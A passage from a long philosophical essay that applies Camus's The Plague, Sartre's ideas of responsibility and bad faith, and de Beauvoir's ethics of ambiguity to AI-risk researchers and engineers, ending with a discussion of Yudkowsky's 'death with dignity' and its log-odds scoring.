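
The arithmetic makes an AI researcher's situation sound simpler than it is. The doctors in Oran can look at the bacillus under a microscope, but AI researchers have no such test for the danger they fear. A person who defends her p(doom) as if she had calculated it exactly has stopped paying attention to evidence. The narrator says that the most hopeless vice is the ignorance of people who think they know everything.

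Camus may also be too hard on the volunteers, who risked their lives when most of the town didn't join them. But Hallam sees why he wanted to play down their courage, and calls the result an "ethic of the ordinary". If people think that only exceptional people do the right thing in an emergency, most of them will leave it to somebody else.

### Grand, Tarrou and Paneloux

The narrator offers Joseph Grand, an elderly municipal clerk, as the hero if readers insist on having one. Grand has spent years rewriting the first sentence of a novel, about a woman riding a horse in the Bois de Boulogne. He keeps the squads' statistics from six to eight in the evening, then goes home to work on his sentence. He says that the plague is here and people have to defend themselves, and he wishes everything were as simple. The narrator ranks heroism just below the demand for happiness. Grand falls ill in December,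 and his recovery is one of the first signs that the plague is weakening.

Tarrou has thought about his reasons far more than Grand has. As a boy he heard his father, a prosecutor, demand a man's death in court. He left home and joined revolutionaries who wanted to abolish a society that put people to death, then found that they executed people too. He concludes that everyone carries the plague, meaning the readiness to kill or to justify killing, and that a person has to watch himself constantly to avoid passing it on. He wants to know whether someone can be a saint without God. Rieux replies that he feels closer to the defeated than to saints, and that he is interested in being a man. Tarrou says they are looking for the same thing, but he is less ambitious.

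After this conversation, Rieux and Tarrou swim in the harbour at night. Tarrou says it would be stupid to live only for the plague, and that there is no point in fighting for the victims if doing so stops a person from loving anything else.

Daniel thinks that Tarrou is the only hero in the book, and that Rieux isn't virtuous because he is not angry enough with the officials to force them to act. This is unfair to Rieux, who argues with Richard in the prefect's office. But when the officials respond with their small posters, Rieux goes back to his patients. He doesn't print his own posters or take the story to a newspaper, although Rambert, who writes for one, has already been to see him. That would be a serious limitation in a danger that depends mainly on political decisions.

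Father Paneloux, a Jesuit, first preaches that the people of Oran have deserved the plague. He then joins the squads and watches Othon's son die. Rieux shouts at him that this child, at least, was innocent. Paneloux says that perhaps people should love what they cannot understand, and Rieux answers that until he dies he will refuse to love a creation in which children are tortured. By the standard of *The Myth of Sisyphus*, Paneloux has made the leap of faith. Boisvert notes in *Camus, The Plague and Us* that the Trappist monk Thomas Merton also found Paneloux's sermons "revolting", but thought Camus was wrong to treat the attitude in them as essential to Christianity.

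Rieux is much less interested in correcting Paneloux's beliefs than Camus was in correcting Kierkegaard's in 1942. He tells the priest that they are working together for something that unites them beyond blasphemy and prayer, and that only this matters. When Paneloux says that Rieux too is working for man's salvation, Rieux replies that salvation is too big a word for him and that he is concerned with people's health. People who work on AI risk could take the same attitude to colleagues whose religion or p(doom) they think mistaken, as long as they all agree about what to do next.

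### Advice to plague doctors

While planning the novel, Camus wrote a short address to doctors in an epidemic. It appeared in French in 1947, and Penguin published it in English during the COVID-19 lockdowns. In *An appeal to doctors fighting the plague*, Camus (2020) starts by imitating old medical handbooks, and he is plainly making fun of some of their advice. He tells doctors to wear a mask, keep a vinegar-soaked cloth under the nose, and carry a sachet of herbs. They should also avoid swallowing their saliva throughout a visit, which he admits is difficult.

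Camus also gives doctors more serious advice. They should come to terms with death before they begin, because fear will weaken them. They should understand the disease they are fighting. Thucydides reported that the doctors of Athens were useless because they didn't know what they were treating. They should drink wine in moderation and keep up a "reasonable joyfulness". They should choose rules, such as a quarantine, and allow no exceptions while the rules are useful, even when they feel moved to.

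Rieux breaks that last rule when he tells Rambert to hurry. Rambert might have carried the plague out of Oran, and a doctor whose job is to contain it should probably have tried to stop him. Camus's sympathy for Rambert makes this easy to miss. A researcher can refuse to blame a colleague who resigns, but she would be wrong to be as tolerant of one who wanted to skip a safety test to get home.

Camus also tells the doctors to fight exhaustion, keep their imaginations alert and never get used to seeing people "die like flies". These are hard to do together, because getting used to suffering is one way tired people keep going. In the novel Rieux does grow numb, and is grateful for it, because he could not otherwise stand watching people die for twenty hours a day. At the end of the appeal Camus admits that a day will come when the doctors can't bear any more, and says he will then have only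 compassion to offer them.

### What Rieux has that Sisyphus lacks

Unlike Sisyphus, whose labor helps no one, Rieux has patients, and they give him a reason to work that doesn't depend on how he feels about the struggle. He would gladly end the plague tomorrow if he could. He can therefore keep working without finding the work fulfilling, as he does for most of the novel.

Rieux also has colleagues, whereas Sisyphus has only his own attitude to sustain him. Grand counts the dead, Castel makes serum, Tarrou recruits volunteers, and each of them can rest sometimes because the others are working. Their friendship helps Rieux through the months when the serum fails.

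Most importantly, Rieux can succeed in part. Even if the plague had killed half of Oran, the patients he saved would still have been alive. This is harder to apply to the researcher, because a catastrophe that kills everybody leaves no survivors. But she may be able to delay it. If her work delayed it by a year, the world's 8 billion people would gain 8 billion years of life between them, as much as if she had given 200 million people forty more years each. She may also prevent smaller disasters before then, and the people she protects will have benefited whatever happens later.

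Rieux's last consolation is that he has survivors to write for. He writes the chronicle so that the town will remember its dead, and to say that there is more to admire in people than to despise. Someone working against a catastrophe that will probably happen can't count on anyone surviving to read what she writes.

### Barthes's objection

Camus wrote much of *The Plague* during the German occupation of France, and most early readers took it to be about the occupation. Its epigraph, from Daniel Defoe, says that it is as reasonable to represent one kind of imprisonment by another as to represent something that exists by something that doesn't. Gilbert's English translation omits the epigraph, as the Los Angeles Review of Books points out, so his readers lost the clearest hint that the plague stands for something else.

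In February 1955 the critic Roland Barthes attacked the novel's allegory in *Club*, the magazine of a French book club. A doctor can fight a microbe, which has no intentions, without hurting anybody, but the Nazis were people, and anyone who resisted them had to decide whether to lie, sabotage or kill. Barthes thought that by turning them into a disease Camus had avoided these decisions and given his characters a morality that stood outside history. He asked what they would do if the plague had a human face. Camus had seen the article in advance, and his open reply appeared in the same issue. Barthes answered briefly in April, and Camus did not respond again, according to *バルト＝カミュ論争再考* (千々岩, 2010), a Japanese study of the exchange.

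Camus replied that the novel was obviously about the European resistance to Nazism. Readers in every occupied country had recognised the enemy, which he had left unnamed so that the book could be used against every tyranny. Compared with *The Stranger*, he said, it moved from solitary revolt to a community whose struggles a person has to share. As for what his characters would do against human beings, he answered that the people whose experience he had drawn on had already fought them, and many had died for it.

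This is a strong defence of the Resistance and of Camus's own part in it, but it doesn't fully answer Barthes, who was asking about the novel. The Resistance shot people and blew up trains, and Rieux does nothing like that. *QE Lecture historique*, a French study guide, records the related complaint that Camus offers a "Red Cross morality", which is adequate when the tools are syringes and scalpels, and asks whether Tarrou would have taken up arms. He probably wouldn't have, given what he says about killing. Camus wrote about violence against human opponents in other works but left it out of this one.

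### The novel during COVID-19

In the spring of 2020, people facing a real epidemic read *The Plague* as a book about one, and it became a bestseller again, according to OUPblog. Guérin (2022), in *La Peste de Camus, roman épidémique*, found in the novel much of what the media had been reporting, including the importance of daily figures and the difficulty of stopping contagion. Dublin Review of Books' *A Timeless Fable* compared the slow officials of Oran with the governments of 2020.

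Doctors and public health writers looked to *The Plague* for ethical guidance. Lescar, a medical student at Lyon, asked in the dissertation *La Peste d'Albert Camus* (2021) whether the novel's medical ethics still applied. *Seven insights from Albert Camus’s Plague about epidemics, public health and morality* (2024), an article in the *Journal of Public Health*, drew lessons from the novel, although its abstract calls the disease "presumably cholera". An OUPblog post asked whether societies had shown the "heroic solidarity" that it credits to Rieux, though he would probably have rejected the phrase. Book sales and essays don't show whether the novel helped anyone through a night shift. But readers easily applied it to the coronavirus because the virus, like the plague, wasn't controlled by people they could argue with.

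### A danger that people build

Barthes's objection is more serious for AI than for COVID-19, because people build AI systems on purpose. Nobody in Oran started the plague, not even Cottard, a criminal who enjoys the epidemic because the police are too busy to arrest him and he can make money from smuggling. Someone who treats the danger from AI as a fact of nature, and asks only how to limit the damage, forgets that companies and governments could stop it at the source.

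Rieux also never has to wonder whether his hospital is spreading the plague, whereas a safety researcher at an AI company has to wonder whether her work is adding to the danger. She can't settle this by saying that decency means doing her job, because the engineer making the system more capable is doing his job too.

Tarrou is more useful to her than Rieux. Tarrou assumes he may be part of the harm and keeps checking whether he is. He had believed in the revolutionaries' cause, but he left when he saw what he was helping them do.

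Most of the people who build AI don't want a catastrophe, and some believe they are preventing one, so they are not much like the Nazis. The narrator's remark that evil usually comes from ignorance is far too generous to the occupiers of France, but it may be fairly accurate about AI developers. If so, opponents can argue with them, refuse to work for them, or persuade governments to regulate them. Readers can learn little about any of this from *The Plague*. The closest example is the meeting in the prefect's office, where Rieux had the better argument but only persuaded the officials to put up a few small posters.

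## What does Sartre's idea of responsibility ask of someone who expects to fail?

Nobody asks Dr. Rieux to justify working in a hospital, but an engineer who helps build new AI models, and who thinks such models may kill everyone, has to justify his job, at least to himself. He may say, "If I don't build it, someone else will." Sartre wrote a great deal about such excuses in the 1940s. He also answered critics who thought his philosophy left people with no reason to do anything, and his answer is useful to a researcher who expects to fail.

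*Existentialism Is a Humanism* (Sartre, 1946), the published text of Sartre's Paris lecture, begins with criticisms of existentialism. Communists accused it of leading to quietism, the view that one may as well do nothing. A Catholic critic complained that existentialists forgot how a baby smiles. Other Christians objected that without God's commandments everyone could do as he liked.

### Existence before essence

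A craftsman who makes a paper-knife knows what it is for before he starts. Its essence, meaning its design and purpose, comes before its existence. Sartre thinks the same would be true of human beings if God had made them. Since he doesn't believe in God, he concludes that people exist before they have an essence.

Sartre argues that humans have no nature because no God designed them, but a wolf has no designer either and still has a nature. He is more convincing when he says that a temperament is not an action. Some people are born nervous, but a person becomes a coward by giving way, and can stop doing so.

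Sartre describes the human situation with three words that he admits are a little grand. One of them, "abandonment", means that God doesn't exist and that people must accept all the consequences. Sartre makes fun of French professors of the 1880s who wanted to drop God but keep all the old rules. He thinks that without God, nobody can prove that a choice was right or blame it on human nature, so people are "condemned to be free".

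Sartre uses "anguish" for what people feel when they realise how much they are responsible for. An officer who orders an attack has instructions from above, but he has to interpret them, and ten or twenty lives depend on his interpretation. Sartre says the officer feels anguish because he has more than one option, and that this anguish doesn't stop him from acting.

"Despair" is the third word, and Sartre uses it to answer the Communists. Before he reaches it, he tells a story about abandonment.

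### The student and his mother

During the war one of Sartre's students came to him for advice. The student wanted to avenge his elder brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. His father had quarrelled with his mother and was inclined to collaborate with the Germans, so she lived only for her remaining son. He could try to reach England and join the Free French, or stay with her. Anything he did for his mother was sure to help her, but if he left, he might spend months in a Spanish camp or end up filling in forms in an office, and achieve nothing.

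The researcher faces a similar choice whenever she weighs her work against her family. She can be sure of helping a few people, or take a small chance of helping many.

Sartre finds that none of the usual guides settles the student's choice. The Christian rule is to love his neighbour, but his mother and the soldiers are both his neighbours. Kant's rule is to treat people as ends and never merely as means, but the student risks using the soldiers who fight on his behalf if he stays, and his mother if he goes. The student himself proposed to follow his feelings and stay if he loved her enough. But the only proof that he loves her enough to stay is that he stays, so he can't consult the feeling first. Asking for advice doesn't help either, because someone who chooses a priest in the Resistance over one who collaborates already knows roughly what he will hear. Sartre told him, "You are free,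 therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

The story shows that some rules fail to settle this case, but not that rules never settle anything. Nobody in it thinks the student might reasonably join the collaborators, for example. In the 1970s the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor raised a more damaging objection, that the student has a dilemma only because his mother and his country both have a claim on him before he chooses. If he invented his values, he could escape the dilemma by deciding that his mother no longer mattered.

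Sartre also ignores what the student could have found out, such as how many volunteers got through Spain. Such figures would have helped, but the student would still have had to decide how much his mother should count against a small contribution to a war. The researcher can rely on estimates when she compares two projects with the same aim, but if her father falls ill in another country, she faces the same kind of choice as the student.

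### "One need not hope"

Sartre uses "despair" to mean a quite calm attitude, which he also calls acting without hope. A man who expects a friend by train assumes that the train will run on time, and Sartre does not object, because that probability affects the man's plans. But Sartre thinks a person should stop concerning himself with a possibility once it no longer affects what he does, since no God will adapt the world to his wishes.

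Marxists told Sartre that he could hope, because he could rely on other people. Comrades in Russia and China were helping now, and others would finish the work after his death. They thought it immoral not to count on this. Sartre answers that he will count on comrades in a group whose movements he knows and can partly control, just as he counts on a train to arrive on time. He can't count on strangers, because they are free. After his death some people may choose fascism, and others may be too cowardly or slack to stop them. Fascism would then be the truth about humanity, he says, "and so much the worse for us".

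Sartre doesn't know whether his social ideal will ever become a reality, but he says he should not give up. He should commit himself and then act on the commitment, according to an old saying that "one need not hope in order to undertake one's work". He knows only that he will do whatever he can to bring the ideal about.

An action can improve the chances of success without guaranteeing it, so the quietist is mistaken in reasoning that, since nobody can be sure of success, there is no point in starting. Sartre describes quietists as people who say "let others do what I cannot do". If nobody can rely on others to prevent a disaster, each person has more reason to help.

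This is better advice for the researcher than Camus's attack on hope, because Sartre lets her keep estimating probabilities. She can count on a colleague to run the test he promised. She can't count on governments to stop the companies, but she still has to estimate how likely that is, since it affects whether she should draft treaties or work on the models. Sartre's remarks about strangers make it easy to forget that a person can take a possibility into account without relying on it.

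Sartre also limits his argument to cases where the probabilities make action feasible. If nothing the researcher did could change the odds, the saying would give her no reason to try. It is traditionally attributed to William the Silent, who led the Dutch revolt against Spain, and the longer version adds that one need not succeed in order to persevere. Sartre omits that half, and the researcher should be careful with it. After ten years of failure with one method, she ought to ask whether another would work better.

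Sartre says that a person is nothing but the sum of his actions, so Racine gets no credit for a tragedy he might have written and didn't. Sartre admits that this may be little comfort to someone whose life has not been a success, and it sounds especially bleak for someone who expects her life's work to fail. But he counts what people undertake, so a researcher's years of trying to protect people matter even if her method fails, unlike the intentions of someone who always meant to help but never started.

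### "This war is my war"

Two years before the lecture, Sartre had made a harsher claim in *Being and Nothingness* (the passage is included in Stephen Priest's 2001 anthology *Jean-Paul Sartre*). If the army calls him up, Sartre writes, "this war is my war". He could always desert or kill himself, so if he does neither, he has preferred the war to both, perhaps out of inertia, fear of what people will say, or concern for his family's honour. He can't treat the war as four years cut out of his real life, because he chooses every day how to live through it. He also has no reason to wonder who he would have been in peacetime, since he doesn't exist apart from his own period. He must accept the war as fully as if he had declared it, "without remorse or regrets as I am without excuse".

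Sartre was himself called up. He served as a meteorologist in Alsace until the Germans captured him in 1940, and spent just under a year as their prisoner, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean-Paul Sartre*.

By responsibility Sartre means being the author of something. A meteorologist in the Second World War can be the author of his own part in it, whether he fights, hides or informs on his neighbours, but not of the war itself. Sartre goes further. He quotes the novelist Jules Romains as saying that there are no innocent victims in war, and adds that people have the war they deserve. But a baby who dies in an air raid is an innocent victim. Sartre has shown only that someone who has a way out and doesn't take it has made a choice, and many people in a war have no real way out.

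The engineer at the AI company has a very good way out, because he could find another well-paid job within weeks. He is therefore more clearly responsible for his work than a conscript was for the war. He can't say that his years at the company are an interruption and that his real life will begin once he has saved enough money.

### Bad faith

In an earlier chapter of the same book, Sartre describes bad faith as lying to oneself. An ordinary liar knows the truth and hides it from somebody else. In bad faith the liar and the victim are the same person, so he would have to know the truth to hide it from himself. Sartre can't explain this as Sigmund Freud could have, by placing the truth in an unconscious part of the mind, because he thinks that everything in the mind is conscious. He argues instead that people in bad faith never quite believe what they tell themselves. They drift in and out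 of it, and they decide beforehand not to ask for much evidence.

His best-known example is a café waiter whose movements are a little too quick and precise, and who bends forward a little too eagerly to take an order. He is playing at being a waiter. Sartre says customers like the performance and dislike a grocer who daydreams, because they want a tradesman to be nothing but his trade. But the man can't be a waiter the way an inkwell is an inkwell. He chooses to get up at five every morning, and he could stay in bed and lose his job.

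In another example, a man on a first date takes a woman's hand. She doesn't want to either encourage or discourage him, so she leaves her hand in his and treats it as an object that has nothing to do with her. Sartre thinks she has still made a choice and has only avoided noticing it.

People can also deceive themselves in the opposite direction, by denying facts. The waiter really is a waiter, and he would be in bad faith if he insisted that he was a diplomat.

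Sartre is suspicious even of confession. Someone who announces that he is selfish treats selfishness as a fixed property, like red hair. He also feels slightly superior to the person he describes, because he was honest enough to say so.

### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

The engineer's sentence contains a prediction and an excuse. The prediction may well be true, since the company would probably fill his post if he resigned, and its competitors would carry on in any case. Sartre would not ask him to deny this, because denying it would also be bad faith.

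The engineer's excuse is that he isn't really the one doing the work, because it will happen anyway. Like Sartre's waiter, he treats his decision to go to work each morning as something that just happens. But whoever builds the system is responsible for building it, and that is the engineer, even if someone else would have built it in his place.

In the 1945 lecture, Sartre mentions people who shrug when he asks what would happen if everyone behaved as they do, and answer, "Everyone does not do so." The engineer says the reverse, that everyone would, but he too says it to avoid thinking about what he is doing. The "someone else" he means is another engineer, who may be saying the same thing about him. If everyone qualified for the job reasons like this, they will build the system together and none of them will feel responsible for it.

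The engineer may also be wrong about how little difference he makes. Suppose that his staying, rather than letting a replacement take over, raises the probability of extinction by 0.00001. That is a hundredth of the amount by which the researcher's project lowers it, and

0.00001 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000.

His job would then cause 80,000 deaths in expectation. He can't measure the true figure, and it might be zero, or even negative if his replacement would be more reckless. But he needs to think about it, and his excuse makes that seem unnecessary.

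He might drop the excuse and tell his friends that he knows he is part of the problem. This sounds more honest, and the description may be accurate. But if he then goes back to work on Monday exactly as before, the confession serves the same purpose as the excuse.

### Stay or resign?

Even if the engineer admits all this, Sartre can't tell him whether to leave, any more than he could tell the student. The engineer might honestly say, "If I go, they will hire someone less careful, so I'll stay and insist on the tests." Sartre offers no way to judge whether that is a good reason. It depends on who would replace the engineer, whether his managers listen to him, and whether employing careful people makes the company look safer than it is.

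Among people in the field, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, while Neel Nanda has stayed at Google DeepMind but says he would leave if he stopped believing that his work reduced the risk. That condition suggests Nanda isn't using his job as an excuse, since someone who was would have no reason to name one. The comparison with Sartre is useful even if neither man has read him.

Sartre might have approved of both decisions. He compares Maggie Tulliver, in George Eliot's *The Mill on the Floss*, who gives up the man she loves because he is engaged to somebody else, with the Duchess Sanseverina, in Stendhal's *The Charterhouse of Parma*, who would have taken him. Sartre calls their moralities equivalent because both women aim at freedom. That is a poor way to judge two decisions about a technology that could kill everyone, though it may be a reasonable way to judge love affairs. People can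 make both decisions freely and honestly, and one may still make catastrophe more likely and the other less.

Sartre does set one limit, saying that a person who wants freedom for himself must also want it for others, because each person's freedom depends on everyone else's. He hardly argues for this, but if he is right, it counts against a company that risks 8 billion lives without asking anyone. It doesn't settle what the engineer should do, because the engineer could claim to be protecting other people's freedom whether he resigned to campaign for a ban or stayed to make the system safer.

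Resigning can be another way of avoiding responsibility. If the engineer leaves and decides that the danger is no longer his concern, he overlooks the fact that his code is still in use and that he knows things about the company that a regulator would want to know.

### Choosing for everyone

Sartre claims that a person who chooses for himself also chooses for all humanity, so that a man who marries commits everyone to monogamy. Sartre reasons that to choose something is to affirm its value, that people always choose what they think is better, and that nothing can be better for one person unless it is better for all. But smokers often choose what they think is worse, and a nurse can believe that nursing is the best life for her without wanting everyone to be a nurse.

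In his commentary on these texts, Priest suggests two things Sartre might have meant. The first is a causal claim that people copy each other, so a man who joins a trade union may lead others to join. This is sometimes true, and a public resignation may encourage more, but most people's choices influence very few others. The second is a logical claim that if something is right for one person, it is right for anyone in a relevantly similar position, because simply being a different person can't make a moral difference.

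The logical version is plausible and much more modest than Sartre's own claim. It also fits badly with his story of the student. If the student may either stay or go, his staying can't mean that every young man in his position ought to stay.

The modest version is enough to trouble the engineer, because he has to allow every other engineer the same excuse. But asking what would happen if everyone did the same can also mislead him. Development would stop if every engineer at every AI company resigned tomorrow, but if only the worried ones resigned, it would continue without them. Sartre's question is therefore more useful for exposing an excuse than for deciding whether to resign, which depends on what would happen if he left, given what the others are likely to do.

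### Responsibility without limits

People who take Sartre literally may end up feeling guilty about everything. He says he carries the weight of the world and is as responsible for the war as if he had started it. A researcher who held herself responsible for AI in this way might measure each evening off in lives lost, and work herself to exhaustion.

Sartre rules out remorse in the same passage. Being responsible for one's own conduct is different from being to blame for the situation, and he thinks it is senseless to complain about a situation or wish it away. But he also says that people deserve their wars, and in the lecture he calls those who hide from their freedom cowards, so it is understandable that readers hear blame in this.

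Unlimited responsibility also makes it hard to decide who should do what, or who should act first, because it holds everyone wholly responsible for everything. Yet the minister who declares a war has done something that the conscript has not, and the head of an AI company can stop a project that an engineer can only leave.

Sartre later thought he had exaggerated how free people are. In a 1969 interview with *New Left Review*, he recalled writing that a man is always free to choose whether to be a traitor, whatever the circumstances, and said he found it incredible that he had believed it.

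### De Beauvoir on failure

Sartre ends *Being and Nothingness* by promising a book on ethics. He drafted one in 1947 and 1948 and then abandoned it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). By then his lifelong companion, the philosopher and novelist Simone de Beauvoir, had published her own, *The Ethics of Ambiguity* (1947). She keeps his view that people are free and have no ready-made values, and corrects much of what is wrong with his account of responsibility.

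Beauvoir begins from the fact that a human being is both a free mind and a body that the world can crush. She calls this ambiguity, and she thinks most philosophers have tried to get rid of one side of it. Because she takes both sides seriously, she can say that people differ in how much they can do. A slave whose masters have kept him from imagining any other life isn't at fault for accepting it, but he is at fault if he sees a way to free himself and refuses to try. Responsibility therefore grows with what a person knows and can do. The engineer, who understands the danger and could leave, has more to answer for than a cleaner in the same building. The researcher has to answer for how she uses her own abilities, not for the whole danger.

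De Beauvoir also has a better account of why other people matter, one that doesn't rely on the idea that each choice lays down a law for humanity. In her conclusion, she argues that a person can achieve freedom only through the freedom of others. Other people have to be able to take up, change or reject whatever the researcher starts. They can't do that if they are dead, so de Beauvoir can explain why gambling with their lives would be wrong even if the gamblers were honest with themselves.

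De Beauvoir begins her account of failure with Sartre's claim that people want something impossible, to be free and yet complete, as God would be. She agrees that they always fail at this, but she thinks that without failure there would be no ethics, because nobody needs to tell a perfect being what it ought to do. She says that to call life absurd is to deny that it can ever have a meaning, whereas to call it ambiguous is to say that its meaning is never fixed and that people must keep winning it. She gives the example of war, in which no army ever destroys its enemy completely. Every victory is therefore in some sense a failure, yet some wars are won and others are lost. Rieux's "endless defeat" was also a partial success, because some patients recovered.

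De Beauvoir compares acting without guarantees to doing science. A scientist doesn't wait for complete knowledge before proposing a hypothesis, because she needs the hypothesis to learn anything. In the same way, people who want to change things have to choose before they can prove they are right. Their choice isn't arbitrary, since they can think carefully about it and revise it, but they should admit that they are taking a risk.

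The comparison fits the researcher's projects well but extinction badly. A scientist learns from a failed hypothesis because she survives the failure. If a company releases a system that kills everyone, nobody is left to learn from it, so the engineer can't defend the release as an experiment. De Beauvoir's advice to act before the evidence is complete applies to efforts to prevent a catastrophe, but it doesn't support people who might cause one.

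Near the end of the book she quotes an old saying, "Do what you must, come what may." She explains that the result is part of what a good will aims at, so the saying doesn't permit anyone to ignore results, though it sounds as if it does. The researcher would be misusing it if she told herself that trying was enough. She has to want the project to work, and to find out whether it is working.

In a 1963 memoir, de Beauvoir wrote that this book irritated her more than any of her others, and she criticised it for being too idealistic. Her criticism is fair, since the book contains little about the laws and institutions that might make a company stop. It also contains no rule for deciding whether the engineer should resign. De Beauvoir says that ethics can offer methods but not recipes. In her method, a person of good will keeps asking whether he is really working for other people's freedom and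 whether his means are defeating that end, while a tyrant is certain of his aims. An engineer who stayed to make the system safer would have to ask these questions again each time the company used his safety work as a reason to build the next system sooner.

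## Who in the AI-risk field uses these ideas, and how closely do they follow Camus?

People who work on AI risk have written one another a lot of advice about carrying on when the odds look bad. Much of it is on LessWrong, a web forum Yudkowsky founded, and the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement that tries to do as much good as it can with limited money and time. Some of these writers invoke Camus or Sisyphus. Others give advice that resembles Camus's, but that doesn't show they got it from him, because anyone who expects to lose and wants to keep working has to decide what to do about hope, and there are few options.

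### Camus and Sisyphus by name

Ollie Base's *On absurdity* (2022) begins with an unsourced line from Camus. The line calls accepting absurdity a necessary experience that "should not become a dead end", because it can lead to a fruitful revolt. Base, who was working at the Centre for Effective Altruism, then describes his colleagues' projects as a baffled outsider might. One person doesn't know how to make AI systems safe, so they look for people who might and encourage them to spend time in the right office. Another flies to Africa to tell people to tell other people to stop putting a harmful chemical in paint.

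Base thinks that noticing how odd this is can keep ambitious people from burning out. They can laugh when a far-fetched plan fails, stop work for the evening, and be kinder to others whose plans sound crazy. He distinguishes this sense of absurdity from hopelessness, in which a person thinks that her work makes no sense although the rest of the world does. Someone who sees the absurdity thinks that nothing else makes sense either, so she might as well relax and have a drink.

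This is closer to Nagel's irony than to Camus, who wanted people to keep feeling the conflict and would have distrusted anything that made it more comfortable. Even in the line Base quotes, accepting absurdity is only the first step, before revolt. Base spends nearly all of his post on that first step, though he wants his readers to keep trying.

The paint campaign also sounds absurd only because Base leaves out the reasons for it. Persuading people who can persuade others is ordinary lobbying. If the researcher found that her project really made no sense, she should drop it, even if the rest of the world made no sense either.

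A LessWrong post called "A view from displacement" borrows more of Camus's language. It refers to hands raised in revolt and ends with the wish that the reader, like Sisyphus, may be happy. The opening lines mention the existential threat from AI, but the post is mainly about losing one's place in the world as machines take over human work. The writer used to believe that clever and hard-working people always find a way to win. Now the writer wants to raise a fist, but knows that it would do no good and can find nobody to raise it to except life itself. The writer finds some help in solidarity with everyone else who has lost out.

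That is a fair reading of Camus, with elements of both *The Plague* and *The Myth of Sisyphus*. But it is advice for living with a loss, and the researcher is trying to prevent one. She also has someone to defy, since particular companies are building the systems she fears.

### Death with dignity

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem (making powerful AI systems do what people intend) or even try very hard. Since survival was out of reach, he argued, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

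At the end, Yudkowsky assured readers who wanted to believe it that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. A colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only this assurance and the title were jokes. MIRI had not given up, and it did not require its staff to share Yudkowsky's outlook. The colleague had surveyed MIRI's researchers a year earlier, and the five who replied put the chance of failure between 66% and 98%.

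"Dignity" suggests a way of bearing oneself, like the scorn of Sisyphus, and Yudkowsky sometimes uses the word that way. He thinks it would look better on humanity's tombstone if somebody had warned the managers of the fatal project, even if the managers found reasons to go ahead. But he also defines dignity exactly, as an increase in humanity's log odds of survival.

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. If *p* is the probability of survival, then

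log odds = log₂ (*p* / (1 − *p*)).

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and a project that doubles the odds adds one bit. Suppose that a project raises the probability of survival from 1% to 2%. The log odds go from

log₂ (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ −6.63 to log₂ (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ −5.61,

a gain of about 1.01 bits. If another project raises the probability from 50% to 51%, the log odds go from 0 to log₂ (0.51 / 0.49), a gain of about 0.06 bits. Both projects add one percentage point, and both save 80 million lives in expectation. Yet the first earns nearly eighteen times as much dignity.

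The scale appeals to people who think the chances are tiny. Yudkowsky remarks that doubling humanity's chances would only take them from 0% to 0%, by which he means a number so small that it rounds to zero. In log odds, that doubling is a gain of one bit. Bits from different projects also add up. If the chance of survival is 1% and seven projects each double the odds, the odds rise from 1:99 to 128:99, which is a chance of about 56%. Yudkowsky agrees that enough dignity would mean not dying at all, but tells his readers not to get their hopes up.

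A short explanation of the idea, *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, starts from the fact that people often do nothing when they see no decent chance of success. To avoid this, they can change their psychology, which is hard, persuade themselves that the chances are better, or change their goal from making humanity survive to raising the log odds that it does. Humanity either survives or doesn't, and a pessimist expects that it won't, but she can still raise the log odds to some degree even if everyone dies. Changing a goal carries its own risks, but a false belief is worse because it distorts other beliefs and the decisions that depend on them.

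Camus would call the change of belief a leap. The change of goal is more like the injection in Richard Taylor's version of the myth, which makes Sisyphus content by changing what he wants. If the researcher came to want bits for their own sake, she would have made herself content in the same way. But she can also use them to measure her progress while still wanting humanity to survive. Yudkowsky seems to intend this, since anything that raises the probability of survival also raises its log odds.

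### Where the score misleads

The two goals can nevertheless recommend different projects when the researcher doesn't know how a project will turn out. Suppose that the chance of survival is 1%, and that she can choose between a safe project that is certain to raise it to 2% and a bold one. The bold project has a one in ten chance of raising it to 20%, and otherwise leaves it where it was. With the bold project, humanity's overall chance is

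0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%,

so it is better than the safe one. But suppose that she works out the bits for each possible result and then takes the average. Going from 1% to 20% adds 4.63 bits, and a tenth of that is 0.46 bits, less than half of what the safe project earns. She would pick the safe project and give up 72 million lives in expectation. To avoid this mistake, she should average the probabilities first, and convert the answer into bits afterwards if she still wants to.

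The score also leaves out delay. Yudkowsky writes that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world instead, perhaps a year later. If he is right, holding back would not improve humanity's log odds of survival, but it would give 8 billion people another year. Dr. Rieux, who knew that all his patients would die eventually, would not have dismissed that extra year.

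### Is there any hope left?

Yudkowsky tells his readers not to invest their emotions in survival, but he does want them to be ready for a "miracle", a surprise that makes the problem easier than he expects. People can use such a surprise only if they have been doing sensible work in the meantime.

Yudkowsky forbids researchers to choose in advance which surprise will save them. A researcher might argue that she should act as if her plan will work, because otherwise everybody is dead anyway. Yudkowsky replies that people who reason like this never stop at one assumption. If she makes three independent assumptions, each with a one in five chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so she is planning for a world that is almost certainly not hers. Camus makes the same objection to the leap, because he wants to preserve whatever he judges to be true.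 Yudkowsky adds a better reason, which is that the researcher will do worse work if she doesn't preserve it.

Yudkowsky rejects resignation just as firmly. When an imaginary questioner asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death and no longer fighting, he answers that this would hardly increase the log odds of survival. So he keeps both parts of Camus's revolt, the refusal of false hope and the refusal of resignation.

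A commenter called AI_WAIFU rejected the goal of dying with dignity with an obscenity, because adopting it meant giving up, at least emotionally. AI_WAIFU also thought that nobody would fight as hard for a dignified death as for utopia, and so intended to plan carefully, put on some anime soundtracks and get to work. In at least one possible world, AI_WAIFU would then look back and know that they had faced the end of the world and won.

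AI_WAIFU takes no view of the odds, so the comment isn't a leap in Camus's sense. But it does imagine a future reward, which is the kind of hope that Camus distrusted. The imagined future is also too flattering, because a researcher who gets to look back will probably see work that made no difference, as the earlier example of 1,000 possible futures showed.

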